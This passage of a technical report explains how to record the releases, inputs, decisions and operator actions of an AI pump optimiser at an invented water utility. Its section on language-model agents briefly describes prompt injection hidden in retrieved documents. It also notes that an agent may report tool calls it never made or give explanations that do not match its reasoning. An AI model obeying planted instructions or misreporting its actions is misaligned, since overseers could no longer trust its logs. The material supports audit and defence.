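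The format also allows only one kind of claim per file. A water company might want separate signed statements that a supplier built the release, that an engineer tested it and that a manager approved it. According to Maruseac, a long chain of such statements could leave a model with tens of signature files, and his group is designing a single file for all of them before it releases version 2. An early proposal put each statement on its own line, but someone could delete a line. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends adopting signing in stages. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) lists these as basic signatures, then linked signatures that trace a model's origins, then structured statements about the model.

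A signature shows approval only if the company reserves the key for approvals. If the whole data team shares one key, the signature on release 15 shows only that somebody in the team signed it. A signature also doesn't show that the signer noticed the missing meters. It stays valid after the company withdraws a release, so releases 13, 14 and 15 may all have valid signatures at the same time, and the company needs another way to determine which one should be running.

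### From approved to loaded

The running release can differ from the approved one for ordinary reasons. An installer may copy only nine of ten files, or a server may restart from an old backup. Someone may replace the input table on disk while the optimiser keeps using the copy it loaded last week. A log that takes the release number from the change-approval system would be wrong in each case.

The running program can supply better evidence in four steps:

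1. At start-up, it reads each part into memory and computes the fingerprint from the bytes it has just read.
2. It builds a manifest from these fingerprints and computes F.
3. It compares F with the signed manifest that staff approved, and does not take control if they differ.
4. It writes F into every decision record.

The program should compute F from the bytes in memory because a file on disk can change after the program has read it. If the optimiser can reload a table without restarting, it has to recompute F after each reload. Storing F with every decision takes about 3.4 megabytes a year (32 bytes, 288 times a day). In the invented case, the records from 00:00 to 04:00 would contain d93e7b64 and the later ones 2ad1905f, regardless of what anyone remembered about the switch.

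The fingerprint still comes from the program itself, so an attacker who altered the program could make it report a false one. Some processors can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, which is harder to fake. The program's own report is enough to guard against the mistakes above, which are more likely in a water works than a forged fingerprint.

Converting a model creates another gap between the approved version and the one in use. Engineers often store a model's weights in fewer bits, a step called quantisation, so that it runs on a smaller computer. Liu and Tsai studied this for language models in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). Developers sign the full-precision weights, but many users run a compressed file that someone else made. In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of such files in one popular format on the model-sharing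 site Hugging Face. Of the 198 with usable files, none recorded the full build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion. The format has no field for this information, so the result partly reflects the format rather than the publishers' care.

They then tried to repeat the conversion for four collections that disclosed their other inputs. They could not reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format from the published information alone. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the missing compression recipe for each part of the model, 7 of 8 files matched exactly on one type of processor and 5 of 8 on another.

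Suppliers convert even small models, such as pump optimisers, to run on the modest computers inside industrial controllers. The operator's manifest should list the converted file, since that is what runs. It should also list the original weights and the conversion settings, or nobody can later show that the converted file came from the model that engineers tested. Checking only that the converted file is close to the original is a poor substitute for these records. Liu and Tsai found that a comparison with enough tolerance for harmless rounding differences could miss a small, targeted change.

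### Bills of materials for AI

For a purchased optimiser, the closest thing to a standard manifest is the supplier's software bill of materials. Governments published two new sets of guidance on its contents in 2026.

In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI systems. The entries fall into seven groups: the document itself, the system as a whole, its models, its data sets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance measures. For each model, the supplier gives a name, version, date, producer and fingerprint, along with the model's origins and known limitations. Data sets also have fingerprints. The infrastructure entries cover libraries and runtime environments and link to a list of hardware. If whoever writes the document has no access to the model file, the fingerprint field should read "unknown".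 The list is voluntary, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published with partner agencies in July 2026, covers all software. Unlike the 2021 version, it requires a fingerprint for each component and a signature by whoever wrote the bill of materials. Writers must also now distinguish between information they don't have and information they are withholding. Each new build or update should have its own bill of materials.

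Neither list would have reliably exposed the change in release 15. Under CISA's guidance, a bill of materials may leave out files that are not code, such as an input table. The G7 list includes a description of how the system prepares its inputs and the date of its last update, which might have changed at midnight. But it requires fingerprints only for models and data sets, and the model's fingerprint stayed the same. The list has no entries for operating limits, objective weights, solver time limits or fallback thresholds.

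When someone discovers a security flaw in a runtime library, an operator can search its bills of materials to see which products contain that library. An accident investigator instead needs a record of the parts that determined a decision, as they were at that site when the decision was made. The operator can start its own manifest from the supplier's bill of materials and add the missing parts.

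### Models that keep learning

Frequent updates make this kind of documentation hard to maintain. CISA acknowledges that delivering a new bill of materials with every change to cloud software may overwhelm both supplier and customer, and suggests automated snapshots as one remedy. Learned models can change just as often. The guidance on AI in OT from CISA and its partner agencies advises operators to keep updating their models with new plant data, and every update produces new weights and therefore a new release.

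Daily retraining is manageable if software writes the manifests. If an optimiser's weights take up 50 megabytes, keeping every day's weights for a year takes about 18 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Each manifest should also list the fingerprints of the previous weights and of the training data. *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers on Article 12 of the AI Act, recommends unique identifiers for data sets and for each training run, so that a team can reconstruct how it produced a model.

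These links help when the data turn out to be bad. If the invented company discovers in June that one meter read too low throughout March, it has to find every release trained on those readings. Maruseac describes a similar use for GUAC, an open-source tool that maps dependencies between software components. Staff mark a data set as unusable, and the tool lists the models trained on it.

Identifying the version is harder when the model learns continuously. If the weights change after every five-minute decision, the optimiser has about 105,000 versions a year, and storing them all would take more than 5 terabytes. The operator could save the weights once a day and recompute the versions in between from the training data. This looks risky given Liu and Tsai's results, in which an unrecorded compiler setting changed the output of a much simpler process than training.

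For most infrastructure, it is easier to run the plant on a frozen copy of the model while another copy keeps learning but controls nothing. At a fixed time, perhaps once a day, the learning copy becomes a candidate for the next release and gets its own manifest. The plant then runs on weights that are up to a day old, which matters little for a reservoir whose demand is similar from day to day. If conditions change so fast that day-old weights are dangerous, the operator needs a fallback more than faster learning.

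### Models on a supplier's servers

When the optimiser runs on the supplier's servers, the operator cannot compute any fingerprints itself.

The best evidence on unannounced changes comes from hosted language models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services from 10 providers over more than four months. The researchers repeatedly requested a single word or word fragment and compared the probabilities the model gave for it. They identified 37 suspected changes, in 29 services from 7 providers. Thirty-four of these affected models whose weights are public, where users might have expected more stability. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they could not share details, and one of the two added that it makes changes regularly.

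These changes were inferred statistically and the providers did not confirm them. Suppliers of industrial software may also control changes more strictly than companies that rent out language models. Still, the finding gives operators a reason to ask their suppliers about model changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, compression and new standing instructions among the ways a hosted model can change, and a provider could make any of them without changing the product's name. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model in the compliance documents may therefore not be the one customers are using.

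If the contract requires a release identifier with every setpoint, F can serve as that identifier, as long as the supplier keeps the matching manifest. The operator still has to trust the supplier's claim that F describes what ran. In an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, Sharif says that no production system signs each output to tie it to a particular model version.

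An operator can also check a hosted optimiser for changes by repeatedly sending it the same inputs. The invented company could store one complete set of midnight readings and forecasts, send it every hour marked as a test, and compare the proposed flow with the previous answer. If the supplier had switched from release 14 to release 15 at midnight, the proposed flow would have dropped from 500 to 100 m³/h by 01:00, three hours before staff intervened. A different answer shows only that something changed, and a steady answer is little evidence about situations the test does not cover. A few dozen test cases, including a heatwave, a burst main and a failed meter, would cover more. For a critical site, running the optimiser on the operator's own computers is better because staff can check the files directly.

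### Many sites and late updates

A company with 40 pumping stations may have no single current release. It may have updated five stations first as a trial, and another may have missed the update because its connection was down. Each station also has its own meters and limits. The company therefore needs a manifest for each station, listing shared and local parts, and a dated history of what each station loaded. It can then compare the release it assigned to each station with the F in that station's decision records.

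Differences can also arise when updates arrive late or in the wrong order. This caused a damaging failure at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, in October 2025, although no learned model was involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how automation in Northern Virginia installed an old plan over a newer one.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's system for translating names into network addresses. AWS changes these addresses constantly as it adds capacity and replaces failed machines, so it had automated the updates. A program called the Planner regularly produced a new plan, which listed the machines that should receive traffic and how much each should get. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans independently, so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

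Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan applied before it. It then worked through DynamoDB's endpoints, the names through which customers reach the service, and tried again whenever another Enactor was updating the same one. This usually took little time. On the night of 19 October it went wrong as follows:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, correctly found it to be newer, and started work. It then ran into unusually long delays.
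2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A second Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At about the same moment, the delayed Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
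5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. The endpoint lost all its addresses at once, and the inconsistent state that remained prevented every Enactor from applying another plan.

From 23:48 Pacific time, programs could not make new connections to DynamoDB in the region. Engineers identified the DNS fault by 00:38 and restored the addresses by hand by 02:25. Customers could connect again by 02:40, as their cached DNS records expired.

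Other services took much longer to recover. The system that manages AWS's physical servers relies on DynamoDB and had lost track of many of them. It tried to register them all again, but the attempts timed out before they could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, and at 04:14 engineers began limiting new requests and restarting parts of the system. Every server was registered by 05:28, but a backlog of network settings then left new virtual machines without working connections. Health checks wrongly reported some of these as failures and removed working equipment from service, until engineers turned off the automatic removal at 09:36. According to AWS, the disruption ended at 14:20, more than fourteen hours after it began and almost twelve after the original fault was repaired.

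The Enactor checked the plan's age at the start of the job but not when it wrote the plan to DNS. Each write was a transaction, an operation that either completes fully or has no effect. This kept two Enactors from mixing their plans at one endpoint, but the transaction did not include the age check. The write should have installed plan 110 only if the plan then in force had a lower number. The system that stores the plan has to compare the numbers and write in a single step, or another update can occur between the two. With that condition, the delayed Enactor's write would have failed harmlessly. Similarly, the clean-up should have deleted a plan only if no endpoint was using it.

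AWS turned off both programs worldwide and said it would fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them on again. It did not describe the fix in detail.

An optimiser's operator sometimes wants to return to an older release. A rule that the highest release number wins would have stopped the invented company's staff from restoring release 14 at 04:00. The company should number its instructions instead. Instruction 41, at midnight, is to run release 15, and instruction 42, at 04:00, is to run release 14. At the moment of switching, the control server accepts an instruction only if its number is higher than that of the last one it accepted. If an installer that had been stuck since midnight resumed at 04:10 and tried to carry out instruction 41, the server would reject it and release 14 would stay in control.

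## Recording each decision

A fingerprint can prove that release 15 was controlling the invented company's pumps at 00:05. To explain why release 15 selected a flow of 100 m³/h, the company also needs a decision record of the optimiser's inputs and proposed output, the command the control server sent, and what people and equipment did next.

The EU's AI Act leaves most of a log's contents to the supplier. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft international standard on logging, suggests that a log entry may include a time, source, event type, data and severity level. These fields are general enough to suit a chatbot, so a pump optimiser needs a more specific list.

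### One record, field by field

The record should give the time of each reading, the calculation, the command and the controller's reply, because these happen at different moments. The control centre polls its stations at intervals, so a reading may already be a minute old when the optimiser uses it. The release fingerprint F comes next.

The record should contain the input values that the optimiser received, each flagged as good, uncertain, bad or substituted. If a meter fails and the software fills the gap with the last good value, the record should contain that substitute and its flag, because the optimiser used it in its calculation. The record should also include important figures that the software derives from the readings and passes to the model.

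A weather service may revise its morning forecast several times overnight without keeping the earlier versions, so the record should contain the forecast values that the optimiser used and the time the service issued them. It should also contain the model's own predictions, since they often show most directly where a calculation went wrong.

The remaining fields record which limits changed the proposal, which command the server sent, whether the controller accepted it, and how the plant responded.

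At the invented company, the software adds up the district meters in the input table and passes the total to the model as the town's demand. At night, each of the four districts draws 100 m³/h. Release 14 would pass on 400 m³/h, but release 15 has only one of the meters in its table and passes on 100. Its record for 00:05 looks like this, with the bulk of the roughly 2,000 readings reduced to one line:

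| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Number 2 of the day, under direct control |
| Release | F = d93e7b64 (release 15), started by instruction 41 |
| Inputs read | 00:05:00 |
| Reservoir level | 3.4875 m, measured at 00:05:00, good |
| District meter 1 | 100 m³/h, measured at 00:04:40, good |
| Other readings | Stored in full, each with its time and flag; all good |
| Town demand passed to the model | 100 m³/h |
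| Weather forecast | Dry, 9 °C at 06:00; issued at 23:00 |
| Predicted demand, 06:00–10:00 | 325 m³/h |
| Setpoint before the decision | 100 m³/h |
| Proposal | 100 m³/h, calculated at 00:05:02 |
| Limits | Flow at most 900 m³/h, level 2.0–5.0 m; none changed the proposal |
| Command sent | 100 m³/h at 00:05:03, from the optimiser's own account |
| Acknowledgement | Pump controller accepted the setpoint at 00:05:04 |
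| Measured response | Flow 100 m³/h at 00:06; level 3.475 m at 00:10 |
| People | No approval required; no operator action |

The flow was low because the predicted morning demand was 325 m³/h. The pumps can deliver 900 m³/h, so release 15 calculated that the town would need no extra water from the reservoir. The actual morning demand was 1,300 m³/h.

Every quality flag in the record is good, but only readings that the optimiser received have flags, so the three meters missing from the input table have none. The fault can still be found from the record. Between 00:05 and 00:10 the level fell by 12.5 mm, which over 2,000 m² is 25 m³ of water, or 300 m³/h. Since the pumps were adding 100 m³/h, the town must have been drawing 400 m³/h, four times the figure passed to the model. Sensor noise could hide a 12.5 mm fall in a single record, but after an hour the level had fallen by 15 cm.

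### Proposed, sent and achieved

At 00:05 the proposed, sent and achieved flows were all 100 m³/h, so logging only one of them would have seemed adequate. After the pump trip at 07:00, release 14 proposed 900 m³/h, the server sent 900 and the remaining pumps delivered 600. An investigator who saw only the achieved flow might conclude that the optimiser had chosen 600, while one who saw only the sent flow might conclude that the town was getting 900.

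Limits can also make the values differ. If the control server had capped the flow at 700 m³/h that morning, the three values would have been 900, 700 and 600, and each gap would have had a different cause. The record should name the limit that reduced the proposal, because staff may have set it for a repair and forgotten to remove it.

The acknowledgement shows only that the controller accepted the setpoint, not that any water moved. If the acknowledgement is missing, the command may have been lost on the way, in which case the controller is probably still holding the previous value.

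The response comes later than everything else in the record. The flow settles within a minute or so, but a useful change in level can take hours. The software should therefore record everything up to the command before sending it, then add the response later under the same decision number. If it waited to write everything at the end, a crash after the command was sent could leave the plant with a new setpoint and no record of where it came from.

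### Decisions to change nothing

Release 15 made 48 decisions between midnight and 04:00. The first set the flow to 100 m³/h and the other 47 left it unchanged. A log that recorded only changes would contain one entry for those four hours.

That single entry doesn't show whether release 15 recalculated every five minutes and output 100 each time, or crashed at 00:01 and left the controller holding its last setpoint. The pumps would behave identically in both cases. The first case would point to a problem with the inputs or the model, and the second to a problem with the server and with whatever should have detected that the optimiser had stopped.

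CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft on logging from May 2026, supports recording decisions even when they change nothing, because its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. For an optimiser on a fixed schedule, the simplest rule is to write one record per cycle, whether or not the setpoint moves. A missing record then means a cycle failed or the log lost an entry.

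### Why the historian cannot stand in for logged inputs

If the log holds only the optimiser's proposals, some of the inputs behind them may be lost, because data historians discard many readings to save space.

AVEVA's *Exception reporting*, part of the manual for one data historian, describes a filter called a deadband. The software that collects values ignores any within a set distance of the last one it reported. When a value falls outside that band, the software reports it and the value just before it.

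Suppose the invented company's historian stores a level only when it has changed by 0.05 m. Under release 15 the level falls by 0.15 m an hour, so the historian stores it every 20 minutes. In the first 20 minutes the optimiser reads levels of 3.4875, 3.475, 3.4625 and 3.45 m. The historian loses half of these readings even if it also keeps the value before each reported one, as AVEVA's software can.

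A second filter may then remove more values. AVEVA's *Compression testing* explains the swinging-door method, which relies on two points being enough to redraw a straight line. The historian holds the latest value until the next one arrives, then checks whether a line from the last stored value to the new one passes close enough to the held value and to any values discarded since the last stored one. If it does, the historian discards the held value. Otherwise, it stores it. A level that falls steadily for four hours might leave only its two end points, unless a time limit forces the historian to store more.

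An engineer could rebuild such a steady fall quite accurately by redrawing the line, but short events are more likely to disappear. The control engineers Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah studied this problem in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses* (2004). In *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* (2025), Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues describe how staff at the oil company Saudi Aramco applied the swinging-door method to artificial signals of 1,000 points each. A smooth temperature signal shrank to 32 points and a vibration signal to 331. When they compressed too aggressively, 35% of brief anomalies went undetected. Because the signals were artificial, the 35% is not an estimate for a real plant, but it shows that a compressed record can look complete and still lack the event that matters.

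Some historians preserve the quality flag more reliably than the value. According to GE, a change in data quality makes its historian write the value it is holding to disk, whereas a flat line normally never would. This helps when a sensor reports its own failure, but not when it freezes and keeps sending the same number marked as good.

An operator can turn off compression for the optimiser's inputs, as AVEVA's software allows. That would fix the gaps, but the historian would still record what the plant measured rather than what the model received. At the invented company, the historian holds good readings from all four district meters. An investigator who rebuilt the inputs from those readings would get a total of 400 m³/h and find nothing wrong. The total of 100 m³/h existed only inside the optimiser, so the optimiser has to log it. The historian is still useful as a separate record of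 what the equipment did.

### What the operator saw and did

Under direct control, the records of people mostly concern limits, overrides and switching the optimiser on or off. With an advisory system, every proposal also needs an account of how a person dealt with it:

- what the screen displayed, including warnings and any values it rounded or left out;
- whether the operator approved, changed or refused the proposal, with the old and new values if they changed it;
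- who acted, when, and how long the proposal was open on the screen;
- the reason, if the operator gave one;
- which other alarms were competing for attention.

The first item matters because people can judge only what they see. Suppose the invented company had used its optimiser to advise an operator. At 00:05 the screen might have shown a proposed flow of 100 m³/h, a level of 3.49 m and a green label marking both as within limits. An operator who approved this would have had no sign that three meters were missing. A record that contained only the approval would make the operator seem more responsible than they were.

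Even when the screen shows the problem, an approval is weak evidence of judgement. People tend to accept what an automated system suggests and overlook what it fails to mention, which is known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions from what was presented as an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of images when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. Part of each gap reflects the help that correct suggestions gave, since the comparison is not with radiologists working alone. But even the most experienced radiologists, with the image in front of them, often chose the wrong category when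 the suggestion was wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied the opposite failure in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that announced important events. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. This is closer to what happened on the night shift at the invented company, where no alarm sounded while the reservoir drained.

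Neither study involved control-room staff, who know their plant and live with the consequences of their decisions. They also face far more repetition than the participants did. An adviser that makes a proposal every five minutes generates 144 approval requests in a 12-hour shift, and staff will probably give the last one less thought than the first.

If an operator approves an AI output after it has been on screen for two seconds, a careful check is unlikely, but ten minutes on screen does not show that the operator checked it, because they may have been on the telephone. A record of what the operator looked at is better evidence. CISA and its partners advise training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors. A control system record that the operator opened the district meters before approving is some evidence of an independent check.

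The design of the screen also affects the record. If a refusal requires a written explanation and an approval requires one click, tired staff will approve more. The company could ask for a short reason in both cases, but only for unusual proposals, so that answering does not become routine. It could also present wrong proposals in a training simulator and count how many its staff catch, which would be a better measure of human review than the number of recorded approvals.

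DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a separate European draft standard, covers human oversight. Its public comment period ran until 7 October 2026, so it may still change.

### Extra fields for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a text-generating model also chooses actions, such as searching documents or calling other software. CISA and its partners write that companies typically use language models in their business networks, sometimes on data exported from the plant. They advise that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. An agent can still influence operations from an office computer, for example by drafting the night's pumping plan for an engineer to approve.

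A list of numerical inputs is not enough to explain such a plan. The record also needs:

- the model's exact version;
- the standing instructions from the developer and the messages from users;
- the text that the agent retrieved, with the name and version of each document;
- every tool call, with the values the agent sent and the result or error that came back;
- the sampling settings;
- the full output, including drafts that it passed to another program.

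Sampling makes these models' answers hard to reproduce. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely fragments, and a number called the seed determines the sequence of random choices. CISA and its partners note that engineers build this randomness in, so the same question can produce different answers. Storing the settings and the seed improves the chance of repeating an answer, but different hardware or a change on the supplier's servers can still alter it, so the stored output is the only reliable copy.

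The record should also include the retrieved text itself, not just a link, because the linked text may change. Suppose the agent plans a low flow because an old maintenance note gives the wrong capacity for a pump. If someone corrects the note the next morning, an investigator who follows the link will see the right capacity and won't be able to tell why the agent planned a low flow. An attacker could also hide an instruction to the agent in a document (prompt injection) and remove it afterwards.

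Both the agent and the tool should log each tool call. A language model can generate a plausible report of an action it never took, so the pump-planning software should keep its own record of each request it receives. The agent's explanation of its choice is also worth keeping, but only as another model output, because it may sound convincing without matching the process that produced the plan.

### How much to keep

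A full decision record for the invented optimiser takes up about 40 kB. It contains 2,000 readings of roughly 20 bytes each: 8 for the value, 8 for the time and 4 for the meter's number and quality flag. The other fields add little.

| Frequency of decisions | Records a day | Storage a day | Storage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every five minutes | 288 | 11.5 MB | 4.2 GB |
| Every second | 86,400 | 3.5 GB | 1.3 TB |
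| Ten a second | 864,000 | 34.6 GB | 12.6 TB |

A year of complete records fits on an ordinary memory stick if the system makes one decision every five minutes. At ten decisions a second, the cost of storage starts to matter, particularly for a company with many sites. Logging can also slow an AI system down, according to the ISO/IEC draft.

Much of the larger volume is repeated data. If the sensors send new readings only every 5 seconds, 50 consecutive decisions use the same inputs. The software can store those readings once and refer to them in each record, which cuts 12.6 TB a year to about 250 GB without losing any data. The decisions themselves, at perhaps 200 bytes each, add about 63 GB a year.

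Operators can save more space by logging selectively. Triggered logging keeps full records only when something unusual happens, such as a reading outside its normal range. Sampled logging keeps a fixed share of records, such as 1 in 20.

A logging trigger works only if someone has anticipated the fault. At the invented reservoir, the obvious trigger is a level below 2.0 m. The level fell below that at about 09:17, more than five hours after release 15 had stopped controlling the reservoir. Even if the software had also saved the preceding hour, the log would contain nothing from the night. The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

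Sampling works better for lasting faults. If the software kept each record with a probability of 1 in 20, it would on average retain records of two or three of release 15's 48 decisions, and any one of them would show a town demand of 100 m³/h. The chance of retaining none would still be about 9%. If a fault affected only one decision, the chance of losing its record would be 95%.

There is therefore little reason to log selectively for an optimiser that decides every few minutes. A faster system could permanently keep a short record of every decision, with the time, release, proposal, command and response, and keep the full inputs for 30 days. At ten decisions a second, 30 days of full inputs take up about 1 TB, even if each record stores its own copy of the readings. Certain events would trigger the system to exempt full records from deletion. One of these should be the start of any new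 release, when an unexpected fault is most likely. At the invented company, this trigger would have saved all the full records from midnight onward.

Full logs also create risks. CISA and its partners warn that attackers can use centralised plant data to plan a more precise attack. A year of pump decisions would show an attacker when the reservoir is lowest and how the optimiser reacts to each meter. If the company or its supplier trains a model on the logs, some of this information may remain in the model after the logs are deleted. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and nothing outside has standing access to the plant's network. A company can export its logs in the same way.

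The company can limit who sees what by keeping plant readings and staff actions in separate stores, linked by the decision number. Engineers studying the optimiser's performance rarely need to know which operator was on duty, so they could see a code instead of a name. An investigator would get the names only after an incident, under rules the company has agreed with its staff.

Those rules also affect the quality of the evidence. If managers use approval times to rate individuals, operators will soon learn to leave each proposal open for half a minute before approving it.

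## Keeping the log complete, ordered and unaltered

The record of release 15's decision at 00:05 at the invented company contains times from the meters, the optimiser's server and the pump controller. These times can be compared reliably only if the machines' clocks agree. If the controller's clock is slow, the record may show the pumps responding to a command before the server sent it. The record is also weaker evidence if adjacent records are missing, or if someone could have edited it since.

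### Why clocks disagree

Most computers and controllers keep time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal. A typical crystal runs fast or slow by about 20 parts in a million, or 1.7 seconds a day, so a controller's clock can be six minutes out after seven months without a reset. People introduce larger errors, for example by typing in the wrong time after a repair. Local time is also ambiguous on the night the clocks go back, because one hour occurs twice. Storing every time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which has no summer time, avoids this.

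The Network Time Protocol (NTP) corrects a clock over an ordinary network. A controller notes its own time, t₁, and sends a request to a time server. The server notes when the request arrives, t₂, and when it replies, t₃. The controller notes when the reply arrives, t₄, and estimates its error as:

((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

Suppose the controller is 360 seconds slow, each message takes 0.01 seconds and the server replies at once. Then t₂ − t₁ is 360.01, t₃ − t₄ is 359.99, and their average is 360. The delays cancel out because they are equal. If they differ, the estimate is wrong by half the difference. On a local network, NTP usually keeps clocks within a few milliseconds of each other.

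The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) uses a similar exchange, but the network hardware timestamps each message as it passes, which removes most of the unpredictable delay. With suitable equipment, PTP keeps clocks within a microsecond. Both protocols need a reference clock, often a receiver that gets its time from the atomic clocks on GPS or other navigation satellites. The satellite signals are faint, and an attacker can jam or imitate them, so a critical site needs a second time source and a local clock accurate enough to bridge an outage.

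How accurate the clocks have to be depends on how close together the events are. If every clock is within e of the true time, the recorded order of two events is certain only when their timestamps differ by more than 2e. Reasonable targets are:

| Use | Accuracy | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering five-minute decisions and pump trips | 1 second | NTP |
| Matching a command to a reply one second later | 0.1 seconds | NTP |
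| Ordering breaker trips on a power grid | 1–2 milliseconds | PTP or satellite receiver |
| Comparing the grid's alternating current at distant points | About 1 microsecond | PTP or satellite receiver |

### A clock six minutes slow

Suppose the clock at the invented pumping station was six minutes slow on the morning of the incident. The pump tripped at 07:00, but the station logged the trip at 06:54. The optimiser's server, whose clock was right, logged a decision at 06:55 to keep the flow at 900 m³/h. In the combined log, the decision appears one minute after the trip, although it came five minutes before.

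An investigator could wrongly conclude from this that the optimiser commanded full flow from a station that had just lost a pump. The investigator might also rule out the 06:55 command as a cause of the trip because it seems to have come too late, when in fact it had overloaded the pump.

The error is visible in the controller's log, which records the command as accepted at 06:49:04, before the server sent it at 06:55:03. If other commands and replies from that morning show the same difference, the investigator can move the station's times forward by six minutes. The investigator should keep the original times in the log and store the correction separately in case it is wrong.

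Resetting the clock can also make the log misleading. If staff move a slow clock forward six minutes, the station's log has a six-minute gap, as if someone had deleted the records. Moving a fast clock back by the same amount makes six minutes of timestamps repeat. The station should therefore log every clock change with the old and new times.

The control centre should also store the time it received each reading. If it polls once a minute and timestamps readings only on arrival, the logged time of a trip can be almost a minute late.

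### Records of the 2003 and 2025 blackouts

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force delivered its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) to the two countries' leaders more than seven months later. Much of the work was putting the events in order. Companies had timestamped their records differently, and not all their clocks followed a national time standard, so investigators had to check the times of many events against other records. Synchronised recorders would have made this much faster.

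NERC's standard PRC-002 requires the owners of selected North American grid equipment to keep the clocks of their event and fault recorders within 2 milliseconds of UTC. The standard does not cover an optimiser's log.

Clocks were still a problem in the blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a press briefing on the results, gives this sequence:

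| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Generators supplying 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Generators supplying 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the continental grid |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

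If two clocks had each been wrong by slightly more than half a second, in opposite directions, the records could have shown the losses at 12:33:16 and 12:33:17 in the wrong order. Many individual trips were less than a second apart. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), an article on an Australian electricity market site, quotes the panel's full report, which says the exact order was hard to determine because not all the data were synchronised accurately enough. The panel also warned that its table of events might omit some trips.

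Missing records were at least as serious. The panel could not establish why some generating units tripped before the blackout, because the fault recordings were missing and the owners all said they had no such data. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that Portugal's and France's grid operators delivered their data on time, but that collecting data from other companies in Spain was harder. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) acknowledges that these difficulties slowed the inquiry.

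Figures in that 2025 briefing also suggest how investigators can notice a missing record. The known trips in the five provinces added up to about 930 MW, but the change in the grid's frequency implied a loss of more than 1,100 MW, so some of the lost generation was apparently missing from the list. The water level at the invented reservoir allows a similar check, because it changes with every cubic metre that enters or leaves, whether or not anyone logged it.

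A Spanish government committee, which finished its report in June 2025, sent 770 requests for information and received answers to most. Some measurements came from wrongly calibrated instruments, some companies lacked the equipment to supply enough detail, and other information never arrived.

The blackout also disabled some of the recorders. S&P Global reported that Spain's grid operator had not yet published its full data for 28 and 29 April because its measuring equipment had failed when the power went out. Recorders, and the clocks and networks they depend on, need their own batteries.

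The panel could still explain the blackout in general terms. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes it to a combination of factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control, which led to a cascade of disconnections. None of the factors it lists is a learned model. The missing records matter more for questions about a particular generator, such as whether it disconnected too early. An inquiry into an optimiser is often similarly narrow, since it may concern a single decision.

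### Making gaps visible

The simplest way to detect lost records is to number them. The invented optimiser should give each log entry a number one higher than the last and never restart the count, even after a reboot or a change of release. If the log contains entries 5,210 and 5,212 but not 5,211, a record has been lost.

Numbering does not reveal a loss at the end of the log. If the last entry is 5,212, the optimiser may have stopped, the connection may have failed, or someone may have deleted everything after it. Regular "still running" entries narrow down the possibilities. An optimiser that makes a decision every five minutes could write one of these entries every minute, and the log server could raise an alarm after three minutes without an entry. The part of the program that makes the decisions should write them, because a separate program might keep doing so for hours after the optimiser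 has frozen.

Numbering also does not reveal a decision that the optimiser never logged, so the control server should keep its own count of the commands it receives. If it counts 288 commands in a day and the optimiser's log contains 287, one command has no decision record.

Network failures cause many harmless gaps. If the connection to the log server is down from 02:00 to 03:30, the optimiser makes 18 decisions, and their records take up about 720 kB. It should save the records on its own disk and send them when the connection returns, keeping the local copy until the server confirms receipt. If a confirmation gets lost, the optimiser will send the record again, and the server can recognise the duplicate by its number. A week of records needs only about 80 MB, so there is little reason for a smaller buffer.

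An investigator can often tell what caused a gap from the numbers and times together:

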